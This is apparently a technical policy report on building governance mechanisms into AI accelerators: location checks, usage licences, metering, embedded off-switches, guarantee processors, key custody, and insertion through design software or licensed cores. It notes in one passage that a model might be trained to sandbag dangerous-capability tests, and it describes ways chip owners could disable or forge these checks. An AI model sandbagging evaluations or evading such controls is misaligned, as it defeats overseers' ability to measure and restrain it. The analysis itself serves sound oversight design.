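| Compute metering | Signed reports | Protected counters and a memory that survives power-off | Keys for combining reports from many chips | Wires from the computing units, memory or network to the block |

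Location verification needs the fewest additions to the security block. The verifier already sends a nonce and gets a signed answer, so it only has to time the exchange. But the chip takes time to compute a signature, and the verifier cannot distinguish that delay from the signal's travel time. Each extra millisecond adds about 100 kilometers to the radius within which the chip could be. A designer could avoid most of this delay by having the chip send a quick reply based on a shared secret and sign the exchange afterwards. If the chip must also shut down when it is too far away, it needs its own clock and a way to stop computing.

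A usage licence reverses the direction of the check, so that the chip verifies a message from an authority. Caliptra can already verify signatures and refuse to run unsigned firmware. It lacks a continuing condition, such as a permission that expires after a month, and a connection that lets it halt the AI calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that manufacturers could partly implement such licences on existing accelerators with a firmware update that requires occasional authorization. The update would be quicker to deploy than new hardware, but only as secure as the chip's existing protections.

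Metering requires the deepest access. Built-in counters like the H100's are only as reliable as the path between them and the block that signs their readings. Petrie and Aarne list four other sources of evidence: the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the chip, traffic between chips and power use. Each can be falsified in a different way, so they recommend using several at once. Power readings are hard to fake without changing the hardware, but they only roughly indicate what the chip is computing. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so measuring the total computation for one model also requires the chips to identify each other and add up their counts.

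None of these functions fits easily inside Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance wants designers to use its reference code without modification, and an AMD security director says in SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* that vendors should not use the project to add their own features. A common core that never changes is easier to review. But unmodified Caliptra could satisfy a law that required only "a root of trust", and the government would then get only identity and firmware checks. Any licensing or metering circuit would have to sit next to Caliptra, under a separate specification.

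### Thousands of blocks in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, September 2025) proposes replacing the single root of trust with thousands of small licensing blocks spread among the chip's computing circuits.

Each block generates its own nonce, which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through its owner. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and, if the signature is valid, adds to a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops a small but necessary function, such as sending data left or right at a junction. Petrie chose an expiring licence rather than an "off" command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that has no internet connection and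 could be anywhere.

Security blocks would take up little of an accelerator's area. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors, and the rest of the block is small. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is more than twenty times the size of OpenTitan's whole chip but only 0.5% of an H100.

The security estimates rest on two arguments. The first is that an old licence can't be reused, because a block will almost never draw the same 128-bit nonce twice. Petrie puts the chance of a new nonce matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10^25. The second is that a physical attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The smallest features on a modern AI chip are too fine for most common circuit-editing tools, and an attacker would need thousands of successful edits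 per chip. Petrie mainly considers a secret, well-funded private project that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and treats a government with physical access as a more ambitious case.

Petrie also sketches blocks that use other methods, in case someone breaks the main one, but his area estimates for these are shakier. One variant relies on a small encryption circuit that he says takes 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process. That looks far too small, since only a few dozen gates would fit. OpenTitan's encryption circuit takes 113,300 gate equivalents. It is larger and more capable than Petrie needs, but 10,000 copies would fill nearly 6% of an H100, while he expects "less than 1%." A compact circuit would fall somewhere in between.

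Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After about 100 monthly licences, an attacker might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a typical new licence. Petrie calculates that this would take around a year at one guess per second. But an attacker who could ask for a new nonce after each failure would do better, because some nonces call for mostly known bits. On average, each of the 50 bits would be right with probability 3/4, so a guess would succeed with probability 0.75^50, or about once in 1.8 million tries, which would take about three weeks at one try per second. The published numbers are therefore too optimistic, but the scheme may still work, because the authorizer could use more secret bits or longer licences.

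Petrie reports no prototype, simulation or layout, and takes his gate counts from other researchers' circuits. Nobody has shown that thousands of blocks can be placed in the busiest parts of an accelerator without slowing it down. The blocks would also have to send their nonces out of the chip. Petrie estimates that this would take about 10 kilobytes, which corresponds to somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes each time, and operators of data centers that are cut off from outside networks may worry that other data could leave with the nonces.

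This is still the most natural proposal for a design software or IP vendor to deliver because, as Petrie points out, designers could add the blocks like any other third-party circuit.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a different arrangement called flexHEG. Each accelerator would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small general-purpose computer that has access to the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys on both chips and could also destroy the accelerator.

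The main advantage of a guarantee processor is that it can run new rules as governments agree on them, whereas the function of an embedded off-switch block is fixed when the foundry makes the chip. The processor could report, without revealing the model or the exact figure, that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. It could also refuse to continue a training run if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on such tests, and call this a very difficult open problem.

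That flexibility also makes the processor harder to build. According to Petrie and Aarne, it would need about 1/192 of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip's computing power to recheck the work of just one of the chip's 192 computing units. They consider several places to put it, including the accelerator's own silicon, where its connections would be hardest to tamper with. Another option is the network card, where it could monitor traffic between machines and a third party could build it without the accelerator designer's help. As a rough guess, they suggest that an extra cost of 1 to 2% might be acceptable in normal conditions, and 5% if regulation required it.

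Any version built into the chip would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI work, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which chips with built-in guarantee processors could not have met even if work had begun when they published in April 2025. They therefore also consider retrofits and firmware. A default in design software would be subject to the same delay, since it affects only chips that designers have not yet finished.

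The proposals also differ in how easily outsiders can inspect them. A single guarantee processor with an open design is fairly easy to audit, and one design could serve accelerators from several companies. Circuits scattered through a proprietary chip are harder for attackers to remove, but Petrie and Aarne note that they are also harder to audit and to transfer to another company's product. A hardened security module like the one CNAS proposed lies between the two, because it is simpler than a guarantee processor but gives attackers a single target.

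Suppliers of design software and cores could provide a guarantee processor as a circuit block, but the hardware manufacturer would have to provide the enclosure, because it surrounds the finished chip or circuit board.

### Who holds the keys

A supplier can deliver a root of trust without any keys in it. In Caliptra, the secret that identifies a chip is created in the factory. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for it, using a protected key-signing machine connected to the production line. If a design software vendor put Caliptra into every accelerator but nobody carried out this step, the circuit would work but outsiders would have no reason to trust it. Including Caliptra by default in design tools is therefore not enough unless the manufacturer cooperates or a rule requires it to.

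Someone at the factory could also load the same secret into two chips, or have the manufacturer sign a certificate for a device that is not a genuine chip. Caliptra lets the owner burn a second random value into the chip on delivery, so that a secret stolen earlier is no longer enough to impersonate it. This protects an honest owner from thieves in the supply chain, but it would not help a regulator who suspects the owner.

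A chip's manufacturer and its owner usually share control over its firmware. Caliptra requires signatures from both, and OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a similar arrangement in which the manufacturer signs an early stage and the owner signs the next. Neither design gives a government a role. A regulator that wanted a say in which firmware runs would need its own key, or would have to rely on the manufacturer to sign only approved firmware.

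The embedded off-switch is different because its blocks contain the authorizer's public key as part of the circuit. Shipping such a block by default would therefore also fix who can approve the chip's use. Anyone who stole the matching private key could issue unlimited licences, and if the authorizer lost every copy, the chips would stop working for good. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together. It also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft but seems to require changing the manufacturing masks for each new key.

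Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control the guarantee processor, from the chip's owner alone to several states acting together. The chip could stop working unless its owner installed an approved update, perhaps every three months. Customers abroad would then depend on continued approval from whichever governments held the keys, which may be hard to accept in countries that have poor relations with those governments.

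### Physical attacks on attestation

CNAS's warning about attackers with physical access to the chip seems to apply to current attestation hardware. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its system for protecting data during computation, which relies on attestation, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They also report that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in the equivalent protections on ordinary processors without physical tampering, and that someone has broken an older IBM security module. In chips without suitable defenses, physical interference can make a signature check accept firmware it should reject.

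The consequences are worse for governance than for ordinary customers. Anyone who extracts a chip's device secret can use another machine to sign reports as that chip. The location check would then time replies from a machine in Malaysia while the real chip ran elsewhere. The forged reports would look genuine, so the regulator would have no reason to investigate.

Designers have mostly responded by stating which attacks they do not protect against. Caliptra's threat model includes interference from outside the package and excludes attacks that open it. The specification still asks chip designers to shield the fuses, so that reading them destroys the chip. An attacker who destroyed a chip to extract its secret could, in principle, use the secret to imitate that chip. But if each chip has its own secret, each destroyed chip yields only one identity, which makes large-scale cheating expensive.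 This is the strongest argument for using existing hardware against smugglers who move thousands of chips.

Petrie and colleagues rely on the sealed enclosure to defend against a state, but Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how well even the best commercial enclosures would resist government-backed attackers. Makers publish little about how their enclosures work, so outsiders cannot easily judge. Petrie and Aarne argue that seals that show tampering could be enough for verification alone, provided inspectors can visit. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras in this way, and a data center operator would struggle to open thousands of sealed accelerators unnoticed. Seals do not help with missing chips, because inspectors cannot examine them.

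## Inserting the block through design software

Chip design software already adds circuits that no engineer drew, and it could add a security block the same way. But the circuits it adds now do not change the chip's normal function, whereas a block that enforces a rule must be able to stop the chip. This limits how much of the work the software can do by itself.

### Circuits that tools already add

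Most automatic additions serve factory testing or save power. For memory self-test, the tool puts a small controller beside each on-chip memory to write patterns into it, read them back and report any difference. Clock gating saves power in idle circuits. Chips store bits in small circuits called flip-flops, which update on each tick of the clock. Where a group of flip-flops changes only under some condition, the synthesis program adds a cell that blocks the clock until the condition holds. Power-control cells let one region of a chip switch off while the rest runs. The designer lists the regions in a separate file, and the tools add the switches and the cells that hold a region's outputs steady while it has no power.

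Scan chains, which are used for factory testing, change the netlist the most. A tester can touch only a chip's external contacts but has to find defects among billions of gates inside. The tool therefore links the flip-flops into long chains, through which the tester can load any pattern of bits and read out the result.

In the netlist, the tool replaces each ordinary flip-flop with one that has a switch at its input. It then wires the flip-flops into a chain and adds a "scan enable" signal that controls all the switches. With the switch in one position, a flip-flop takes its next bit from the chip's logic, as before. In the other position, it takes the bit from the previous flip-flop in the chain.

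Suppose a chip has three flip-flops, A, B and C, chained in that order, and C normally stores the result of A AND B. With scan enable on, the tester sends in 0, 1 and 1 over three clock ticks, which leaves A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. It turns scan enable off for one tick, so the chip's own logic writes A AND B into C. The tester then turns scan enable back on and reads the chain, starting with C. In a good chip, C holds 1. If a defect has fixed the AND gate's output at 0, C holds 0 and the factory rejects the chip.

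Engineers must then confirm that the rewiring caused no problems. A program called an equivalence checker holds scan enable at "off" and proves that every flip-flop in the new netlist receives the same value as in the old one, whatever the inputs. Another program checks that the chains are complete and calculates what share of possible defects the test patterns would detect. Timing software rechecks the chip because each switch adds a small delay.

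The same method could verify part of a security block's insertion. Suppose the block sends a one-bit "permit" signal to the circuits it controls. With permit fixed at 1, the checker would prove that the chip still behaves as designed. A separate proof would be needed to show that the controlled circuits stop when permit is 0. Scan insertion has no equivalent of this second proof, which would also require someone to define "stop".

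Anyone with access to a chip's scan chains could also defeat the security block by shifting the device secret out of the chip or loading a full usage allowance into the block's counter. Designers of security chips therefore keep secrets out of the chains or disable scan access before the chip leaves the factory. An automatic flow would have to apply these precautions to every design.

### DARPA's attempt to automate security

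The most direct attempt to insert security automatically came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that DARPA sought proposals for Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), a 48-month program worth about $75 million, with phases of 15, 18 and 15 months. DARPA (2019) quoted the program's manager, Serge Leef, as saying that a modern chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it had to be secure. Large companies could pay specialists to add security by hand, but smaller ones could not, so most chips went largely unprotected.

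DARPA (2020) chose two teams. Synopsys led one, with Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring firm UltraSoC and three universities. Northrop Grumman led the other, with IBM and two universities. The goal was to cut the time needed to turn a chip's architecture into security-hardened RTL from one year to one week.

Part of the work was a "security engine", a block that would defend the chip against side channels (leaks through power use, for instance), malicious circuits, reverse engineering, and supply-chain fraud such as cloning. Northrop Grumman and IBM also planned a cloud-based system to manage the chips' keys and certificates. Synopsys led the work on "system synthesis", in which a designer sets limits for power, area, speed and security, and the software assembles a chip that meets them. DARPA's *AISS* describes the intended result as a chip with two partitions, one for the application and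 one for security.

*NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef* (Leef, 2021) gives the example of a controller for a car's power doors and windows. The designer sets goals of 2 for performance, 9 for size, 3 for power and 3 for security. The security goal has its own parts, including goals of 7 for supply-chain attacks and 1 for malicious hardware. The software then searches up to billions of possible designs and shows the user the best ones. Existing tools could already estimate size and performance quickly, but Leef listed quantifying security among the unsolved problems.

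AISS let the designer trade security against size or speed, but a government mandate would need a minimum setting that the designer could not lower. The program was also meant for companies that lacked expertise. Elinoff (2020), in *DARPA Doubles Down on Chip-Level Cybersecurity*, named Qualcomm, Intel and Google's TPU partner Broadcom as examples of the large companies that dominate hardware security. The main AI chip designers probably already have the skills to add a security block, so automation would save them time but would not give them a reason to want one.

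AISS also stopped at RTL, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would have given designers a text description that they could still edit. In Leef's slides, later stages belong to other DARPA efforts, one to check security rules at RTL, gate and layout level, and another, still only a concept in 2021, to fix weaknesses that arise during layout.

The two suppliers, Synopsys and Arm, expected to use the results in their own products. Synopsys (2020) planned to supply its existing security cores and to build the new flows around TestMAX, its product for adding test circuits. TestMAX was a sensible starting point because test tools already add logic that can be reached from outside the chip, and in Leef's slides the factory records each chip's unique identity during its first electrical test. Borza (2020) wrote for Synopsys in *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* that the work would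 help shape the security in the company's products in "five to 15 years", or 2025 to 2035. Goodenough, in *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*, hoped to bring the results into Arm's Corstone and CryptoIsland product families.

AISS began in June 2020 and was planned to run for 48 months, so it should have ended in mid-2024. No public results from after 2024 have been found, and nothing public shows whether either team reached the one-week goal. DARPA's program page still lists only aims. HigherGov's *Electronics Technology*, a summary of the agency's 2026 electronics budget, does not name AISS among current programs. This is consistent with the program having ended, though the summary may be incomplete. Synopsys and Arm may also have built parts of the work into their products without announcing it. AISS shows that both suppliers would work on automatic insertion when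 a government paid them, but it is not evidence that the method works on a chip as large as an AI accelerator.

### Where a mandate could enter the design process

Mandatory insertion is still hypothetical, but the way the tools work suggests how it would run at RTL, at synthesis or at layout.

| Stage | What the tool would do | What it could enforce | What it could not enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
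| RTL | Generate the block's code and connect it to the chip's clock, reset, fuses and internal data links | That the design includes the block when testing begins | That the code stays unchanged, because the designer can edit it |
| Synthesis | Add the block's gates from an encrypted library and check its connections | That the program writes no netlist unless the block is present | That the signals reaching the block are genuine, or that nobody edits the netlist afterwards |
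| Layout | Place a finished layout of the block and route its wires | That the block is physically in the layout file, with its sensitive wires shielded | That the block controls anything important |

The block is easiest to add at RTL, because the designer's normal testing then covers it. Adding it at synthesis makes it harder to remove, but the engineers' RTL simulations would not include it unless the vendor supplied a model, and equivalence checking would flag it as an unexplained difference. At layout, the vendor would need a separate version for every manufacturing process, and the new control wires could slow parts of the chip that engineers had already tuned. The most practical approach would probably be to generate the block at RTL and check at synthesis and layout that it is still there.

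These checks assume that the tool processes the whole chip, but engineers usually synthesize the pieces of a large chip separately and join them during layout. A synthesis program working on one-twentieth of an accelerator can't detect whether another piece contains the security block. Layout software often handles a finished piece as an outline with connection points, without its internal gates. Sign-off is therefore the first stage at which software reliably processes every shape in the design.

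The tool would also need to recognize an AI accelerator. It could estimate a chip's peak speed from its clock rate and its number of multipliers (the circuits that do most AI arithmetic), and require the block if that speed exceeds a threshold. But each of the 12 pieces of silicon in AMD's MI455X has its own layout file, and some of them might fall below the threshold even though the complete accelerator exceeds it.

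### Choosing what the block can stop

A design tool can place a block, but it cannot reliably identify which functions the block must be able to stop. A netlist contains gates, wires and names that the designer chose, so a multiplier used to train AI models may look just like one used to scale video.

Clock gating offers the easiest way to add a stop function. A clock-gating cell lets the clock through when its enable signal is 1. The tool could change that condition to

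new enable = old enable AND permit

so that the flip-flops behind the cell freeze whenever the security block withdraws permission. The change is small, repeats a step that synthesis programs already perform, and suits existing equivalence checkers, because fixing permit at 1 restores the original circuit.

A tool that changed every clock-gating cell could freeze the circuits that receive a new licence, and the chip might never restart. It could also freeze the memory controller, and the chip would lose its data. The right cells have to be chosen, and usually only the designer knows enough to choose them. The designer could list them in a file, much as designers already list the regions that may lose power. But a designer who wanted to escape the rule could list the video decoder instead of the main computing circuits, and the tool would still report a correct insertion.

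A detailed standard could narrow this loophole, for example by requiring permit to control at least 95% of a chip's multipliers. Synthesis programs could check this for the multipliers they generate, since they choose the circuit whenever the RTL contains a multiplication. Checking would be harder for multipliers that engineers designed by hand or that a supplier delivered as a finished layout.

How much the designer must specify depends on the block's purpose. A standard block could provide most of what location verification needs. For a usage licence, the designer must list the circuits to stop, and for metering, someone must identify signals that reliably show how much work the chip is doing. Having design software insert the block by default therefore suits location verification much better than metering.

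### Using licence keys to enforce the insertion

EDA vendors can already stop customers from running their programs. Alexander Petr of Keysight EDA, a smaller vendor, says of such tools in Semiconductor Engineering's *Building AI Without Guardrails*: "You can't use them unless they're licensed." In a typical arrangement, the vendor sends the customer a licence file that lists the products, the number of simultaneous users, the newest version covered and an expiry date. The file also identifies the customer's licence server, and the vendor signs it so that any change makes it invalid. When an engineer starts a program, it asks the server for permission and will not run unless the server approves. The server first checks the signature, the date and the number of users.

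This controls access to the program, not the contents of the chip. A design file that the customer has already written does not expire with the licence. To enforce a security block, the vendor would have to make the final file depend on it, perhaps as follows:

1. The program checks that the block is present and that its permit signal reaches the listed circuits.
2. If the check succeeds, the vendor signs a hash of the finished layout.
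3. The foundry recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and rejects any layout without a valid one.

Any edit to the layout would invalidate the signature, so the check would have to come at the end of sign-off. Storing the signing key in the program would be unsafe, because a customer could extract it and sign anything. The vendor could keep the key on its own server and receive only the hash and the result of the check, but the customer's computer would still produce that result. The vendor would need proof that the customer was running an unmodified program, which is the same problem that attestation is meant to solve for chips. The vendor or foundry could avoid this problem by running the check on a computer it controls. Chip companies guard their layouts closely, and they would be more willing to send them to the foundry, which needs the files anyway.

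The software could also make the chip depend on the block through "logic locking", which appears in the example security engines on Leef's slides. The software adds gates throughout the chip that give correct results only when they receive a secret key. For example, it might invert a signal and add a gate that inverts it back only when a key bit is 1. If the security block supplies thousands of such bits, the chip gives wrong results when the block is removed. Logic locking can protect a designer against a foundry that wants to copy the chip, but it would be weaker against the designer, who has the original RTL and could synthesize it again with another vendor's program.

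Vendors could instead write the requirement into the licence contract. Leef's slides outline standard terms under which vendors would give DARPA's contractors cheap access to tools and IP for research, but the contractors could not sell products derived from the work or use them in production. Such terms govern what a customer does with the resulting design, as a ban on manufacturing accelerators without a security block would. The vendor would have to enforce that ban against some of its biggest customers, through audits, lawsuits or a refusal to renew the licence. A legal duty would give it a stronger reason to enforce it. Dana Neustadter, a product director at Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that compliance "becomes essential" where there are mandates and liability, although she was discussing rules for AI in general.

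### Mixed tools, old versions and customers' scripts

Customers combine tools from several firms. A team might synthesize a chip with Synopsys, lay it out with Cadence and verify it with Siemens. The programs exchange netlists and layouts in standard formats that anyone can read, so a security block that Synopsys added would reach Cadence's software as ordinary gates, with nothing to mark them as protected. The vendors would need a shared way to label the block and sign each file, and the labels and signatures would stop at any vendor that did not take part. Unlicensed or Chinese tools could omit the check for the block.

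Many companies also choose a software version at the start of a project and keep it until tape-out, because a new release may produce a slightly different circuit. They can generally do this easily, since a licence key for a new release usually runs older ones too. To exclude releases that lack the block, the vendor would have to issue a different kind of key, which would disrupt chips already in progress and remove the versions customers use to fix bugs in older products. A workable rule would probably exempt designs that had already begun, but this would give companies a reason to start projects early or falsely claim that they had.

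Customers' own scripts are harder to control. Engineers usually run design software through long scripts that set its options, start each step and edit the netlist between steps. Late fixes often use commands that delete a cell or reconnect a wire. The same commands could delete the security block, or leave it in place but disable it by tying its permit signal permanently to 1. Existing tools let a user mark cells that the software must not change, but the user can remove the mark. A vendor could create a mark that only the vendor could remove, but engineers could still edit the netlist with another program, since it is a text file. Later checks on the layout or the finished chip would then have to find any disconnected block.

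### The cost of testing the design again

Most of the expense of inserting a block would come from testing how it works with the rest of the chip. The supplier can test the block itself once for all customers, but each designer would have to check that it starts in the right order, tolerates changes in clock speed and power, and never stops the chip by mistake. The last check matters most to customers, because a fault in the block could halt thousands of accelerators at once.

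Leef's slides cite a projected cost of more than $500 million to design a 5-nanometer chip. Wong and colleagues estimate that testing takes up to 70% of project effort. If it took the same share of a $500 million cost, testing would cost $350 million. Repeating 1% of the testing would then cost $3.5 million, and repeating 10% would cost $35 million. The true figures could be well below this, because the $500 million may include software and other work that the block does not affect.

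The added design time also depends on when the block arrives. If a new tool release adds it after the RTL freeze, Leef's estimate that security doubles design time gives a rough upper limit of six to nine extra months, although he was describing security work done by hand across a whole chip. A supplier that wanted designers to keep the default block would announce it well in advance and then change it as rarely as possible.

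### How much of the chip a block would use

Area is a much smaller obstacle, as the transistor counts given earlier suggest. The H100's 80 billion transistors sit on a die of about 800 square millimeters, or roughly 100 million per square millimeter. At that density, the same designs would take up the following space:

| Design | Size | Area | Share of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance's upper estimate | Less than 1 mm² | Less than 0.13% |
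| A circuit the size of OpenTitan's whole chip | 17 million transistors | 0.17 mm² | 0.02% |
| 10,000 embedded off-switch blocks | 400 million transistors | 4 mm² | 0.5% |

A real layout would need more room because designers leave space for wiring and shielding. Even if every block took up three times its estimated area, a single root of trust would use less than 0.4% of the die, and the 10,000 off-switch blocks together would use about 1.5%.

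The larger figure could matter on a chip this size. Manufacturing machines can't print a die much bigger than 800 square millimeters in one exposure, so designers can't simply enlarge the chip to make room. If computing circuits filled half the die and all the space for the off-switch blocks came from them, the chip would lose about 1% of those circuits, or 3% with the extra room for wiring. Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed that an extra cost of 1 to 2% might be acceptable without regulation.

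### How long the change would take

The slowest part would be replacing the chips already in use. Suppose that every accelerator shipped after the 1 to 4 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for changing the leading designs contains the block, that older chips stay in use, and that the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of G each year. After t years of shipments, the total has grown to G^t times its original size while the older chips still provide the original amount. The share of computing power with the block is therefore

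share = 1 − 1/G^t

If computing power doubles every year, G is 2. After two years the total is four times as large and the older chips provide a quarter of it, so chips with the block provide the other 75%. The next table gives the time needed to reach other shares at three assumed growth rates.

| Yearly growth in AI computing power | Years of shipments to reach 50% | To reach 80% | To reach 90% |
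|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

If total computing power doubles every year, chips with the block would provide 80% of it about 3.3 to 6.3 years after the tool's release, or between spring 2030 and spring 2033 for a tool released in January 2027. Rapid growth shortens the wait because new chips soon outnumber old ones, so a slowdown in chip purchases would lengthen it.

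The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because manufacturers often keep selling an older design after its successor appears. It also assumes that customers adopt the new release immediately, but a company that signed a three-year software licence just before the change could keep starting designs without the block until its old keys expired.

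## Supplying the block inside licensed circuit designs

Design software can place a security block, but it usually can't identify which circuits the block should be able to stop. The vendor of a licensed core can, because its own engineers designed the circuit. A firm that sells memory interfaces, for example, could build a stop function into the interface and test it once for all customers. After delivery, however, the customer may be able to change the circuit, and how easily depends on the licence.

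### What Arm controls under each licence

The simplest Arm licence covers a finished core, which Arm's engineers design and test. The customer receives the source code and picks from a list of options such as cache sizes. Kundojjala and colleagues write that more than 70% of Arm's new licence agreements since 2019 have used its Flexible Access program. Customers in the program pay a yearly fee to try cores from Arm's catalogue and owe royalties only on chips they put into production. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists 329 licences for Flexible Access and 56 for Total Access, a broader subscription for larger customers.

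Arm also sells compute subsystems, in which it has already connected the processors to each other and to the circuits around them. It can deliver a subsystem as RTL or as a finished layout. Under an architecture licence, like Apple's, the customer designs its own core. Since March 2026 Arm has also sold a complete chip, the AGI CPU.

| What the customer buys | What Arm decides | How a customer could drop a default block |
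|---|---|---|
| Finished core, as source code | The circuit, apart from listed options | Edit the source, probably in breach of contract |
| Subsystem, as source code | The circuit and its internal connections | Edit the source and retest the subsystem |
| Subsystem, as finished layout | Almost everything inside the layout | Alter the layout by hand, or ignore the block's signals outside it |
| Architecture licence | How the processor must behave toward software | Leave the feature out, if the architecture makes it optional |
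| Arm's own chip | Everything | Attack the finished chip |

Arm told investors in its filing for the year to March 2025 that delivering designs in source form limits its ability to trace misuse. It also said it has few technical barriers available to stop unauthorized use, such as remote authorization, which EDA programs check for when they start. Arm would have the same weak defenses against a customer who deleted a security block from its source code, and it would probably not find out unless someone examined the chip.

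### How TrustZone and Confidential Compute spread

TrustZone, which Arm introduced in the early 2000s, shows how widely a security feature can spread across a vendor's catalogue of designs. It divides a processor into a normal world, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure world for jobs such as checking a fingerprint. Each memory request carries an extra bit that marks which world it came from, and a filter in front of the memory blocks normal-world requests for secure addresses.

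TrustZone is optional in Arm's architecture, but it spread because Arm built it into the application cores that most phone chip designers licensed. Within about a decade, nearly every smartphone had it. To use it, the chip designer must also supply the memory filter, the protected keys and the start-up code. A chip could lack the filter even if its processor passed every Arm test. Commercial demand pushed designers to add these parts. Video services, for instance, reserve their best picture quality for devices with protected playback.

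Architecture licensees such as Apple can leave out optional features. Developers who have ported Linux to Apple's recent Mac processors report that these chips lack the privileged mode TrustZone depends on. Apple relies on its separate Secure Enclave instead.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, announced in March 2021, protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. It adds two more worlds, one for protected virtual machines (called "realms") and one for the most trusted firmware. A table records which world may use each small piece of memory, and the hardware checks it on every access. A customer can ask for a signed statement about the realm and the platform beneath it before sending any data.

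This feature is also optional, and the chip's designer must provide a root of trust to sign the statement. Arm's Neoverse V3 server core, which supports the extension, came out in early 2024. Microsoft announced its Cobalt 200 server chip with Confidential Compute in November 2025, about four years and eight months after Arm announced the extension. At the same pace, a governance feature that Arm announced in January 2027 would reach servers around September 2031.

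Arm uses a set of programs called the Arm Compliance Kit to check whether a processor executes instructions as the architecture specifies. If Arm made a security block compulsory, the kit could test for it, and a core without the block would no longer count as compliant. This would close the gap that Apple uses. But the kit tests the processor, usually before the chip reaches customers, so a designer could pass the test and then ship firmware that leaves the block off. Evaluation of the whole chip is voluntary. Under PSA Certified, a scheme that Arm helped to found, outside laboratories examine a chip's security at its maker's request.

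The release of a new architecture version is a natural time to add a compulsory feature, because licensees already accept new terms to get faster cores. For example, heise online reports that fees rose for all licensees with Armv9.

### Where the Arm core sits

Arm's annual report names AMD, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA as customers, which covers nearly every major designer of AI accelerators. The list doesn't show which of their chips contain Arm technology, and in AI data centers Arm is strongest in the server's main processor. Arm says its architecture accounted for more than half of deployments at the major cloud providers in 2025 (The Business Times, *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates but investors unimpressed*, 2026). It also says that Cerebras, OpenAI, Positron and Rebellions are integrating its AGI CPU alongside accelerators.

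A block in the main processor could prevent the accelerator from starting, but someone could then move the accelerator to another machine, such as one with an Intel processor. A server's root of trust may also be outside the main processor. *Модули безопасности Axiado войдут в состав серверной платформы Arm AGI*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that Arm's own AGI server platform will use a plug-in security module from another company, Axiado, that has its own chip.

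An Arm core can also sit on the accelerator, where it might load firmware, monitor the temperature and communicate with the server. Whether a block in that core could stop the arithmetic depends on how the designer connected the core to the compute array, the thousands of multipliers that do the AI work. If the array needs the core only at power-on, a block there can prevent the chip from starting but can't stop it once it is running. If the core assigns each job, the block can prevent the next one from starting, but an operator could load a single job that runs for months. A block that controls the array's clock or memory can stop the array within a fraction of a second.

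Engineers could test whether the array depends on the block by simulating a job with the block held in reset. If the job finishes, the array doesn't need the block. The block could still sign reports, which is enough for location verification, but it could not enforce a usage licence. Arm can't settle this itself because the customer designs the wiring between the core and the array.

### What memory and link cores already offer

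Accelerator designers are more likely to license interfaces than processors. The main interfaces connect the chip to the stacked memory beside it, to other accelerators, and to the server through the PCIe standard. The large EDA firms are concentrating on licensing interfaces. Kundojjala and colleagues report that Synopsys is selling its processor cores to the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, and that Cadence's core revenue grew by nearly 25% in 2025.

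An interface core usually has two parts. The controller, which organizes the traffic, arrives as source code. The physical layer, which drives the electrical signals, generally arrives as a finished layout. Existing security features are mostly in the controller, where the customer can edit them.

PCIe has the most complete set of security features. Under a protocol named SPDM, a device proves its identity and which firmware it is running by signing a challenge, much as in attestation. The two ends then agree on secret keys, which an optional part of the PCIe standard, Integrity and Data Encryption, uses to encrypt traffic and detect tampering. Synopsys, Cadence and Rambus all sell PCIe controllers with this option. For memory, vendors offer modules that encrypt data as it leaves the chip. Links between accelerators vary more. NVIDIA's NVLink, which the company says can encrypt traffic on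 Blackwell chips, is its own design and does not depend on one from Synopsys or Cadence.

Synopsys presents its security products as a set of modules. Neustadter and van der Leest (2026) write in the company's *Securing AI at Its Core* that security "is not an optional feature" and that AI chips need hardware to authenticate devices, manage keys and control access. An authorization check could be built from these functions. But in every product of this kind, the chip's owner decides who gets access, and a governance rule would have to give that decision to someone else.

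### Tying authorization to a link or to memory

One advantage of the PCIe controller as a carrier is that SPDM messages can already pass through a small mailbox in the device, which software on the server can read and write. A security block could send its nonce and receive a signed licence through the same mailbox, so designers would not need to add a new route off the chip. The block could then release encryption keys for the link only while the licence was valid. PCIe lets the two ends change keys without interrupting traffic, so the block could stop supplying new keys once the licence expired.

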